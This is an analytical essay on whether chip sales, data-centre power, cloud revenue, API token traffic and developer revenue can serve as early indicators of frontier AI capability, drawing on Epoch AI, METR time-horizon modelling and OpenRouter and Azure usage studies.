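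Many companies rent chips by the hour, at prices that are available almost continuously and reflect chip supply and demand. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that prices per chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

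Rental prices are most useful alongside sales figures. When sales rise and rental prices fall, as in 2024, supply seems to be catching up with demand, but when both rise, buyers seem to want more than the industry can deliver. Neither pattern shows whether buyers are training better models or serving more customers with existing ones, and only training better models bears directly on capability.

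The quarterly results of the cloud divisions (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) come later but record what customers pay to rent computing power, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. However, the results also include sales of storage, databases and ordinary computing, and they leave out chips that a parent company keeps for its own use, since those bring in no cloud revenue. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. The other half, which includes research at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, would not appear in the division's results.

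### When the seller pays for the purchase

Chip sales can also grow faster than independent demand. Capital spending by the big cloud companies has risen by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow or raise money, and in AI some of that money comes from suppliers. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems.

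Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer. The developer spends the money renting compute, and the cloud company uses the rent to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's revenue rises by as much as $10 billion, although no customer outside the three companies has paid anything. Nvidia also has a smaller arrangement of this kind. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on chips that Nvidia sold to other companies and then rents back. The sums are small, since Nvidia's software and cloud services together brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion from compute.

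Chips that a supplier has financed can still train a model, so sales still measure the compute input correctly. But those sales are much weaker evidence that customers find AI more useful. Supplier finance also makes the indicators less independent. If investors lost confidence in one large developer, its compute spending, the cloud companies' revenue and the chip makers' sales could all fall together. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services. Epoch thinks this is very likely OpenAI.

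### Power and satellite images as a check

Analysts can check chip sales estimates against data-centre power capacity, because chips need electricity to run. The January 2026 total of 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips. The total therefore implies roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If analysts could find only half of that, either the sales estimate would be wrong or many chips would be sitting in warehouses.

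Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of large data centres. This evidence is hard to fake and doesn't depend on anyone's accounts, though it can't show what a data centre is computing. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site that month to 300,000 in June 2025 at the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic.

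An earlier dataset, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gives a slower rate. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Their power needs doubled every year. The dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, so it can be used to check the growth rate but not the total. All of these rates are close to those from the sales data, which makes it unlikely that large numbers of the chips sold are missing or idle.

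Power figures can also be used to estimate a single developer's compute. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

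The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000. This gap hardly affects the estimated level of compute, but it does affect estimated growth. OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 during 2025 according to the power method, and 3.2 according to the spending method. The theory discussed below depends on the growth rate, which is this uncertain even for OpenAI, the best-documented developer.

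### Who uses the chips

World sales would be a good proxy for frontier training if the leading developers used most of the chips, but they don't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
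| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These medians add up to 6.1 million. The world's operating total was about 16 million if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two. The five developers therefore used roughly 38% to 51% of that total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% to 24%. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, such as those that choose Instagram's ads and posts, or serves smaller developers and other cloud customers.

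Only part of a developer's compute goes into making better models. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference; R&D had a larger share the year before. At Anthropic, research and training still accounted for most of the compute bill in 2025. OpenAI's R&D half is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world's operating capacity, and final training runs use a small part of it. If they use a tenth, the ratio that one of the studies below assumes, they take around 0.5% of the world's capacity.

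Total chip sales can track a developer's compute even if the developer uses only a small share of the world's chips, as long as that share is stable. OpenAI's share has been rising. Its compute grew about 17-fold in two years by the power method, much faster than the world total. Chips also move between developers without any new sale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, built by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). That is one-fourth of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and none of it would have appeared in chip sales for the quarter when the deal was made.

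Epoch's companion dataset, *Data on AI Chip Owners*, can't solve this problem either, because it records who bought the chips, and most frontier developers rent theirs.

### From a sale to a released model

Colossus 1 also gives an idea of the delay between selling chips and releasing a model. In Epoch AI's data, the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents on September 2, 2024. xAI used the site to train Grok 3 and released the model five and a half months later, on February 17, 2025.

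Epoch AI assumes that chips go live 1.5 to 6 months after Nvidia books their sale. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may book the revenue when it sells to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives anything. On Epoch AI's assumption, Nvidia booked the sale of Colossus's first 100,000 chips between early March and mid-July 2024, and the whole path from sale to release would have taken 7 to 11 months.

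Nvidia published its results for those months in May and August 2024, so a forecaster could have seen the sales six to nine months before Grok 3 came out. But the forecaster could not have told from the accounts what the chips were for. Nvidia sold about 1.2 million H100s and H200s in the first half of 2024, and the first 100,000 chips in Colossus were about 8% of them.

xAI built the site unusually fast. Where a developer has to wait for a new building or a power connection, the delay is longer, and where it can put new chips into an existing data centre and use them to run experiments or improve a model it has already trained, the delay may be shorter. There isn't a single lag that a forecaster could put into an equation, and the lags probably change from year to year as bottlenecks move from chips to buildings and back.

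### Compute growth and the time horizon

So far this is all about inputs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out how growth in compute should carry over into METR's time horizon. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is the compute used in training. A is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms. When A doubles, a developer can get the same result with half as much compute. The product A·C is called effective compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

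If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute R. The growth rate of the horizon is then

g_Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g_R

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Compute therefore counts twice, once in the training run and once in the experiments that improve the algorithms. In the years to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. Given the model, this implies that γ was constant as well, so that F is a power law. If that continues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

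The paper estimates γ at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. It also quotes an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. Together these give a multiplier of 0.89. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's record, in which compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, implying a multiplier of about 1.

Both series follow exponential trends, so the historical record alone is weak evidence of a link between them. Better evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the logarithm of its training compute for two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family came out at about the same time, so a shared time trend can't produce a relation between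 time horizon and compute.

A single slope for both families and all benchmarks accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 data points, which span about four orders of magnitude of compute. Some of the remaining error probably arose because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, so the smaller models used much more compute than an efficient training run would have needed for the same performance. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

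This is decent support for a power law, but I would not rely on it heavily, because most of the horizons in the test are not direct measurements. The researchers inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores and measured Llama's with less care than METR normally takes. The test covers only two families, neither from a developer at the frontier in 2026. The largest models also fall a little below the line even after the correction. A curve that bends fits slightly better, at 97%, and would mean that each further increase in compute yields less.

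The assumptions about research matter more. In the basic model, experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so neither human researchers nor AI systems doing research can speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research could change the result much more, since a developer can add them much faster than it can hire people. If that happened, capability would accelerate without a corresponding rise in chip sales, and a nowcast based on those sales would miss it.

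The model also includes no delay between acquiring compute and releasing a better model, though Whitfill and colleagues say in a footnote that there must be one. The omission is harmless for a long-range forecast, but a nowcaster has to decide which quarter's chips to match with which quarter's models, and the theory gives no basis for that choice.

The paper uses the model to forecast a slowdown. OpenAI internally projects that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. On these figures, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer with the bending curve. For a one-week horizon at 50% reliability, for example, the delay is seven years instead of two.

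### Algorithmic progress, and GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Whitfill and colleagues use the same framework to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They divide the growth of the horizon by γ to get the growth of effective compute, then subtract the growth of training compute. This gives algorithmic progress of a factor of about 3.5 a year, so a developer would need less than a third of the compute to get the same result a year later.

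The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, though, so the data hardly constrain it. Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. Low estimates tend to cover a narrow stage, such as how much compute a model needs in its first round of training to predict text equally well. High estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's score falls. Catching up is easier than leading because a later developer can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match, so the high estimates probably overstate how fast algorithms advance the frontier.

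The range affects how much of the growth in effective compute a chip-based nowcast can capture. The training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, training compute accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute (in logarithms). If they improve by a factor of 60, it accounts for only 27%. Sales figures don't capture the rest, except to the extent that experiments on those same chips produced the better algorithms.

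GPT-5 shows how large that invisible part can be. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five months earlier, in February 2025, yet it scores 12 points higher on the ECI. At 15 points a year, that is nearly ten months of progress. GPT-4.5 got most of its ability from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more effort into the later stages, in which models learn to reason through problems.

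OpenAI's total compute is a better guide to this pair of models than training compute. Its fleet grew about 4.5 times over 2025 by the power method, so if growth was steady, it nearly doubled between the two releases. This fits Whitfill and colleagues' choice of total research compute as the input, because OpenAI's experiments would have included the work that made the later stages of training effective. But this is only one pair, and nearly everything at OpenAI was growing at the time.

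Epoch expected the drop in training compute to reverse in the next generation. If so, GPT-5 was a deviation that a forecaster could treat as noise. If developers instead keep finding ways to improve capability with less training compute, GPT-5 was an early sign of a structural break in the relation between training compute and capability. A forecaster can't tell which is true from one model, and may have to wait several model generations to find out.

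### What a surprise in chip sales is worth

Suppose Nvidia and the other chip makers report quarterly sales 10% above what the model predicted. With sales growing 2.5 times a year, one quarter's sales make up about a fifth of all chips ever sold, so the total stock is 2% larger than expected. If the leading developers get their usual share and time horizons grow in proportion to compute, horizons will eventually be about 2% longer. With a doubling time of four and a half months, that is four days of progress. On the ECI, it is less than 0.2 points, while the standard deviation of a single score is about 2.

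If sales stayed 10% above the forecast for a whole year, the stock would be only 6% larger and the ECI about half a point higher. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing about the level of capability from an ordinary surprise in chip sales, even if every step from sales to capability holds.

By contrast, the effects of a lasting change in the growth rate accumulate. When growth in chip capacity falls from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls by 23%. If capability followed in proportion, the ECI would rise by 11.5 points a year instead of 15. After a year, the 3.5-point difference would be large enough to notice. Chip sales are therefore more useful for setting the drift in the nowcasting model than for correcting the latest estimate of capability. If Colossus is typical, this quarter's sales affect models released two to four quarters from now, so forecasters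 have known for months about the sales that affect today's models.

The record since 2024 is discouraging for this approach. Growth in chip sales fell sharply after 2023, so a forecaster relying on total world sales would have expected capability progress to slow by 2025. Instead, the ECI has risen faster since April 2024 than it did before. The 2023 surge in sales could explain a one-time jump in the 2024 models, but not a faster rise lasting more than two years.

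Part of the explanation is that the leading developers didn't slow down. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, because it was taking a larger share of the world's chips. But quadrupling every year means doubling every six months, while Ho and colleagues estimate that time horizons doubled every four to five months. OpenAI's research compute also grew more slowly than its total compute, since a larger part went to serving users in 2025. Something besides compute was contributing more than the theory allows for, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024.

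The link between world chip sales and the frontier may well become stronger. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the top two developers start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry as a whole, so a slowdown in chip sales would limit their growth almost directly. A coefficient estimated on the years when their share was still rising would understate how much chip sales matter in this later period.

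## API traffic and the models people choose

API records list the model and token count for each request, so they show how much work customers send and which models they choose for it. Chip sales don't show which models the chips will run.

### The available records

The most detailed public record comes from OpenRouter, the leading router, which offers several hundred models through a single API and takes a fee of about 5%. Its website lists daily tokens for each model, and two of the studies below scraped their data from it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses licensed records of tokens, requests and spending for each anonymous account, model and day. Weekly traffic in these records rose from 11.4 billion tokens in January 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026, or about 22-fold a year.

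Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token use. They start from the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month that Google announced in 2026 and add an allowance for the other large providers, for a total of 5 to 7 quadrillion. OpenRouter's roughly 100 trillion is 1.4% to 2% of that total, so their figure is at the top of the range.

This traffic isn't typical of AI use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens, and roleplay and technology for about 15% each. These shares rest on a small sample. OpenRouter classifies about 0.25% of prompts and uses at most the first 1,000 characters of each, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

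OpenRouter's data leave out companies that buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, and people who use ChatGPT or another developer's own app. Fradkin (2025) notes in *Demand for LLMs* that Cursor, a popular coding tool, doesn't use OpenRouter, at least not publicly. OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, often at young companies, and they change models easily. The average account uses more than five models, and 70% of accounts use models from at least two providers.

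Microsoft Azure's records cover more established companies. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, used them to track each firm's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. More than half of these firms used only one model in a given month. The service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, more than four times what OpenRouter would have handled at its April rate. But few models on Azure besides OpenAI's were widely used, so its records are of little use for studying competition between developers. The firm-level data are also not public.

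Google's monthly totals cover far more tokens than either, but they aren't broken down by model, so a forecaster can use them only to measure volume.

### Token growth in early 2025

In Fradkin's data, which run from January 11 to April 11, 2025, OpenRouter's daily traffic grew about fivefold, from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion. Daily revenue, measured as the list price of customers' tokens, grew about 2.4-fold, from $85,000 to over $200,000. Over roughly the same period, the highest ECI score of any model rose from 142.7 to 144.9.

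Suppose a forecaster had matched the long-run growth in tokens, about 22-fold a year, to the ECI's 15 points a year. Each doubling of tokens would then correspond to about 3.4 points, and a fivefold increase to nearly 8. The ECI actually rose 2.2 points, less than the 3.75 predicted by its trend alone. The token-based forecast would therefore have been off by about 5.6 points, compared with about 1.5 for the trend. This is only one episode, and the 1.5-point error is well within the noise of the index. The 5.6-point error is about two standard deviations of the difference between two scores.

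Revenue growth also shows that the mix of traffic changed. Fradkin valued all tokens at April 2025 prices, and on that basis average revenue per million tokens fell from about $1.70 in January to $0.80 in April. Price cuts can't explain the drop, so customers must have moved to cheaper models or sent a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. A likely cause is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released on February 5. It scored well below frontier models on benchmarks but soon had more traffic than the comparable models in Fradkin's study.

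### Why token counts rise without better models

Most tokens are text that customers send in. In Fradkin's data, the average model received 734 million tokens a day and generated 55 million, a ratio of 13 to 1. A programmer who attaches a whole codebase to a question instead of one file can multiply the token count many times, even if the answer is the same.

Agents increase the token count even faster because they work in many steps. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the task's record, and the agent's software sends the whole record to the model each time. A 20-step task then uses 420,000 tokens, and a 40-step task uses 1.64 million, almost four times as many. Borri and colleagues count a request as agentic if the model calls an outside tool. The share of tokens in such requests rose from near zero in 2024 to 52.2% in the last full week of their data.

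Much of this is repeated text. Providers cache the repeated opening of a prompt and charge much less to read it again, but each reading still adds to the count. Cached text rose to roughly 40–50% of all tokens in the same data, so leaving it out would cut the latest figure by up to half. That correction is small for a series that grew more than a thousandfold, but it equals about two or three months of growth.

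Reasoning tokens have a similar effect on output. Aubakirova and colleagues count them as output tokens, so a one-line answer that took thousands of reasoning tokens looks like an answer thousands of tokens long.

Better models are part of the reason people use agents and long reasoning, since nobody would run a forty-step task on a model that usually fails by the tenth step. This is the strongest argument for treating volume as a sign of capability. But a better model may also use fewer tokens, because it solves the task in fewer steps or because its developer trained it to reach the same answer with less reasoning. A weak model that keeps retrying uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time.

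Price cuts also raise the token count. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect using open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, so several companies may sell access to the same model at different prices. They compared sellers of the same model on the same day across 32,539 observations, allowing for lasting differences between sellers. The estimated elasticity was −1.11, so a seller that halves its price sells about 2.2 times as many tokens and earns about 8% more revenue. Ignoring differences between models gave an estimate of only −0.55, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

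Total demand must respond less to price than demand for a single seller does, because some of a seller's additional tokens come from other sellers of the same model, and OpenRouter's software sends more requests to cheaper sellers when the customer doesn't choose one. If every price fell by half, total tokens would probably rise in the short run, but total spending would fall. The long-run effect may be much larger, since firms need time to find new uses. The lowest price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, so demand for old capability alone could have produced enormous growth in tokens.

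OpenRouter's own growth is another complication, because its traffic depends on which apps use it. In the week before April 11, 2025, two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used at least 546 billion tokens, or about 31% of the platform's traffic at a rate of 250 billion tokens a day. Cline alone accounted for 18%. If Cline had switched to another router, OpenRouter's count would have fallen by nearly a fifth without any customer using less AI.

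The token count can also understate progress. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that companies such as Uber and Amazon have started to limit their token bills after a period of almost unrestricted use. If many large customers do this, token use could grow more slowly while models improve as fast as before.

### A usage factor built to explain share prices

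Borri and colleagues combine tokens, spending and users into one weekly series, which they call the AI factor:

AI_t = 0.665·z_tokens + 0.559·z_dollars + 0.496·z_users

Each z is the weekly change in the logarithm of that series, minus the average change and divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The weights come from a principal component analysis, which is also the first step of a dynamic factor model. The factor captures 56.5% of the variation in the three growth rates.

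A sudden surge in cheap tokens affects this factor less than it affects a simple token count. In a week when tokens grow one standard deviation faster than usual, while spending grows one standard deviation slower and the number of users grows at its usual rate, the factor is 0.106, close to its average of zero.

The paper is about share prices, though. For every US company in the sample, the researchers regress weekly stock returns on the AI factor and the market's return over 13 weeks. The coefficient on the factor is the company's AI exposure. Each week they sort companies by exposure into five equal groups. Shares in the most exposed group earned 0.604 percentage points a week more than those in the least exposed group, with larger companies weighted more heavily. An earlier version, *AI Premium* (2026), reported a difference of 0.641 points.

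AI exposure measures how a company's share price moves with growth in AI use. It depends on which companies investors expect to gain or lose, so it doesn't measure how capable the models are. The high-technology industry's average exposure is close to zero, and AMD, which sells AI chips, has one of the most negative exposures in the S&P 500.

The underlying factor doesn't measure capability either. It uses no benchmark scores, and subtracting average growth removes the long-run trend, so the factor would average zero over two years of steady growth whether the frontier had moved a lot or not at all.

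Across 29 model releases by leading developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over the five trading days around a release. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the difference fell to 0.9% and was significant only at the 10% level. So investors may treat some releases as important news about AI, but a forecaster would still have to show that the factor predicts changes in the ECI, which Borri and colleagues did not test.

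### Usage around a new release

The choice between models should be better evidence of capability than total use. Fradkin followed daily traffic around three releases in early 2025: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each, he picked likely rivals and checked whether their traffic fell when the new model arrived. This design assumes that nothing else equally important happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter.

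Traffic to all three new models jumped and then settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet quickly took much of the traffic from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but traffic to OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama showed no obvious change. Traffic to Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without a matching fall for any of its rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took no visible traffic from other models, though for part of the period customers could use only a free trial version with strict limits.

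Fradkin concludes that some models expand the market instead of taking customers from rivals. He may be right, but his charts show tokens, not market shares, and total traffic was growing by about 70% a month. A rival whose traffic stayed constant would have lost about two-fifths of its share in a month. The charts therefore can't rule out that new models won customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival. Demirer and colleagues found that the full release of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share as growth in traffic to DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 flattened.

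Customers left older models more visibly on Azure. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply. GPT-4o was clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models, so this resembles the switch from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7.

The leading models on OpenRouter change quickly. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of traffic that month, but only about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. Old models don't always disappear quickly, though. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined traffic to open models through another router, AI Ping, in the last quarter of 2025. Older versions of Alibaba's Qwen and of DeepSeek still had a significant share of requests after newer ones were available. Companies that have tested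 their products with one model have a good reason to keep using it.

Total traffic shows almost none of this. Demirer and colleagues marked the major releases of 2025 on a chart of all OpenRouter tokens and found that only one, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, clearly disturbed the trend. This was a fast, cheap coding model that xAI promoted through partnerships with coding apps and subsidised prices. A forecaster tracking only total tokens would have missed the improvements at the frontier and noticed only the effect of this promotion.

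### The capability of the models in use

Demirer and colleagues also matched tokens to benchmark scores. They used the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which at the time combined eight benchmarks into a score between 0 and 1. The index covered 48.9% of the models, but those models processed 87.2% of the tokens. The researchers gave each token the score of the model that processed it and took the median score, which is one form of usage-weighted capability.

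The median rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report the same result in the 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. A passage from that version, included in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the rise to firms using lower prices to buy better AI instead of just saving money.

In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, well above the model that served the median token, and 90% of tokens went to models at or below about 0.6. GPT-4 had scored 0.24. Other models then made some small gains, and OpenAI's o1 added about 0.16, the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. That would put o1 a little above 0.40, so the median token at the end of 2025 went to a model roughly as capable as the best one a year earlier. By the same rough calculation, the best score rose by about 0.25 during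 2025, while the median rose by 0.14. Demirer and colleagues warn, however, that equal steps on the index may not represent equal improvements.

Part of the rise in the median could come from a change in what customers use models for. Programming tokens went to models with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. If programming grows faster than other uses, the overall level rises even if nobody switches models. This effect is probably moderate, because with an average of 0.35 for all other uses, a 40-percentage-point increase in programming's share would raise the overall average by only 0.06.

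Scores matched by model name are also approximate. Li and colleagues point out that companies selling access to the same open model can run it with different limits, speeds and numerical precision, so customers may get a somewhat different service from the one the benchmark measured.

A more basic problem with using usage-weighted capability to nowcast the frontier is that a new model can't enter the calculation until someone has tested it. By then, the forecaster already knows from the test scores whether the frontier has moved. The series is, however, a good measure of how quickly existing capability reaches paying customers.

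### Quality that benchmarks miss

Customers may still know things about a model that benchmarks don't show. They try it on their own work, which developers can't train it for as easily as they can for a public test. They notice whether it follows instructions through a long session and whether its code is easy to maintain. They also pay for every request, so a poor choice costs them money.

In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude also scored lower on a coding benchmark, at 60.4% without extended reasoning compared with Gemini's 72.9%. But Fradkin found that Claude was the most popular model in both of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini a strong second. Either programmers valued something the benchmark missed, or they chose Claude for reasons unrelated to quality.

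A simple demand equation shows how a forecaster might turn such choices into an estimate of quality:

q_A − q_B = ln(s_A / s_B) + η·ln(p_A / p_B)

Here q is quality as customers see it, s is a model's share of tokens, p is its price, and η is how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose two models have equal shares at prices of $3 and $1.25. With η = 1.1, the quality difference is 0.96, so the expensive model would get about 2.6 times as many tokens as the cheaper one at equal prices. But the elasticity of 1.11 applies to sellers of the same model, and customers probably respond less to price when the models differ. With η = 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

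Open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet most tokens go to closed models. A chart by Demirer and colleagues shows the open share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and returning to 25% by December, although they write that it stays below 30%. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third in late 2025.

This could mean that closed models are better in ways the benchmarks don't measure. It could also mean that customers worry about privacy, want a company to call when something breaks, trust a familiar name, stick with a model out of habit, or have software designed around it. So the "quality" in the equation is everything besides price that makes customers choose a model.

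Two features of the OpenRouter data could help separate these explanations. First, apps such as Cline let their users choose among models. These users work in the same program, so differences in software matter less, though the app's designers may still have adjusted it to suit one model. Second, model developers sometimes test an unreleased model on OpenRouter under a false name, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.1 early as "Optimus Alpha". Customers who don't know who made a model can't choose it for the brand. But Optimus Alpha was free, so its popularity partly reflected the price.

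How long customers stay might be even more informative. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some models have a group of early users who stay much longer than later ones. They suggest that these models were the first to meet a particular need. If so, lasting use by the first customers could be a sign of new capability. But it takes months to observe, and by then the leading model has usually changed.

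### What each series can contribute

The table compares four ways of using the same traffic.

| Series | What besides capability changes it | Early 2025 | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Agents, prompt length, caching, prices, new customers | Rose about fivefold | Volume of AI use |
| Spending | Price changes, choice of cheaper models, new customers | Rose about 2.4-fold | Economic importance of AI use |
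| Share won by new models | Price, brand, software, free offers | Claude 3.7 replaced much of Claude 3.5's traffic within weeks | Quality compared with existing models |
| Usage-weighted capability | Mix of tasks, speed of adoption | Median of 0.30 in January | Spread of existing capability |

Spending is a better measure than a token count because cached text and cheap models add little to it, but it still mainly measures adoption. In Demirer and colleagues' price analysis of 152 models, benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in price, and two models with the same score could differ in price up to 100-fold. Spending may therefore rise because customers do more work or pay more for it, even if the best available model hasn't changed.

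Only the share of API traffic that new models win is very informative about capability, and it is useful because it is independent of benchmarks. If a new model's ECI score is 3 points above its predecessor's but customers who have tried both go back to the old one, a forecaster has reason to suspect that the benchmark gain is misleading. The share takes a few weeks to settle, and by then a leading model usually has enough benchmark results for an ECI score, so traffic usually doesn't provide an earlier signal.

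To use it properly, a forecaster would follow accounts that were active before each release, so that new customers don't affect the result, and count only their spending on paid models for one kind of work, such as programming. The forecaster could then compare the share that each new model won with its improvement on the ECI over the model it replaced. The account-level records that Borri and colleagues used would support most of this, but none of these studies has tried it. Changes in the lead on Epoch's index since early 2024 provide perhaps twenty cases, compared with 14 quarterly observations for a regression on totals. Twenty cases would be enough to detect a strong relation but probably not a weak one.

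## Developers' revenue as an indicator of capability

The main argument for using revenue instead of token counts is that customers who pay for a model's output have presumably judged it worth the price. Cached text and cheap models add little to revenue, as with spending on OpenRouter, but a developer's revenue also includes sales to the many customers who never use a router.

Revenue depends partly on token counts, though. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for use, which its share prospectus calls a "pay-for-intelligence" model. So an agent that takes twice as many steps to do the same task brings in more money.

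### How the AI Futures Project uses revenue

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, added revenue to its forecasting model in August 2026. The group wants to estimate when there will be an Automated Coder, its term for an AI system so good at programming that the leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It had previously extrapolated METR's time horizon, but it wasn't clear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

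The forecasters fit an exponential curve that relates the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading model developer. They find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so the relation is roughly:

rise in ECI = 15 · log10(new revenue / old revenue)

A doubling of revenue corresponds to about 4.5 points on the ECI. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first built an Automated Coder, find the matching ECI score, and use the rest of their model to estimate when AI will reach it. Because they tie revenue to capability rather than to dates, a slowdown in data-centre construction would delay both revenue and capability in their model.

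They don't expect revenue to keep growing at its past rate. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but their median estimates of current growth are only five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, if the ECI rises by 15 points a year, it rises by 18 to 21 points for each tenfold increase in revenue. The milestone revenue is a guess, but even if it is ten times too low, the predicted date is only 1.2 to 1.4 years too early.

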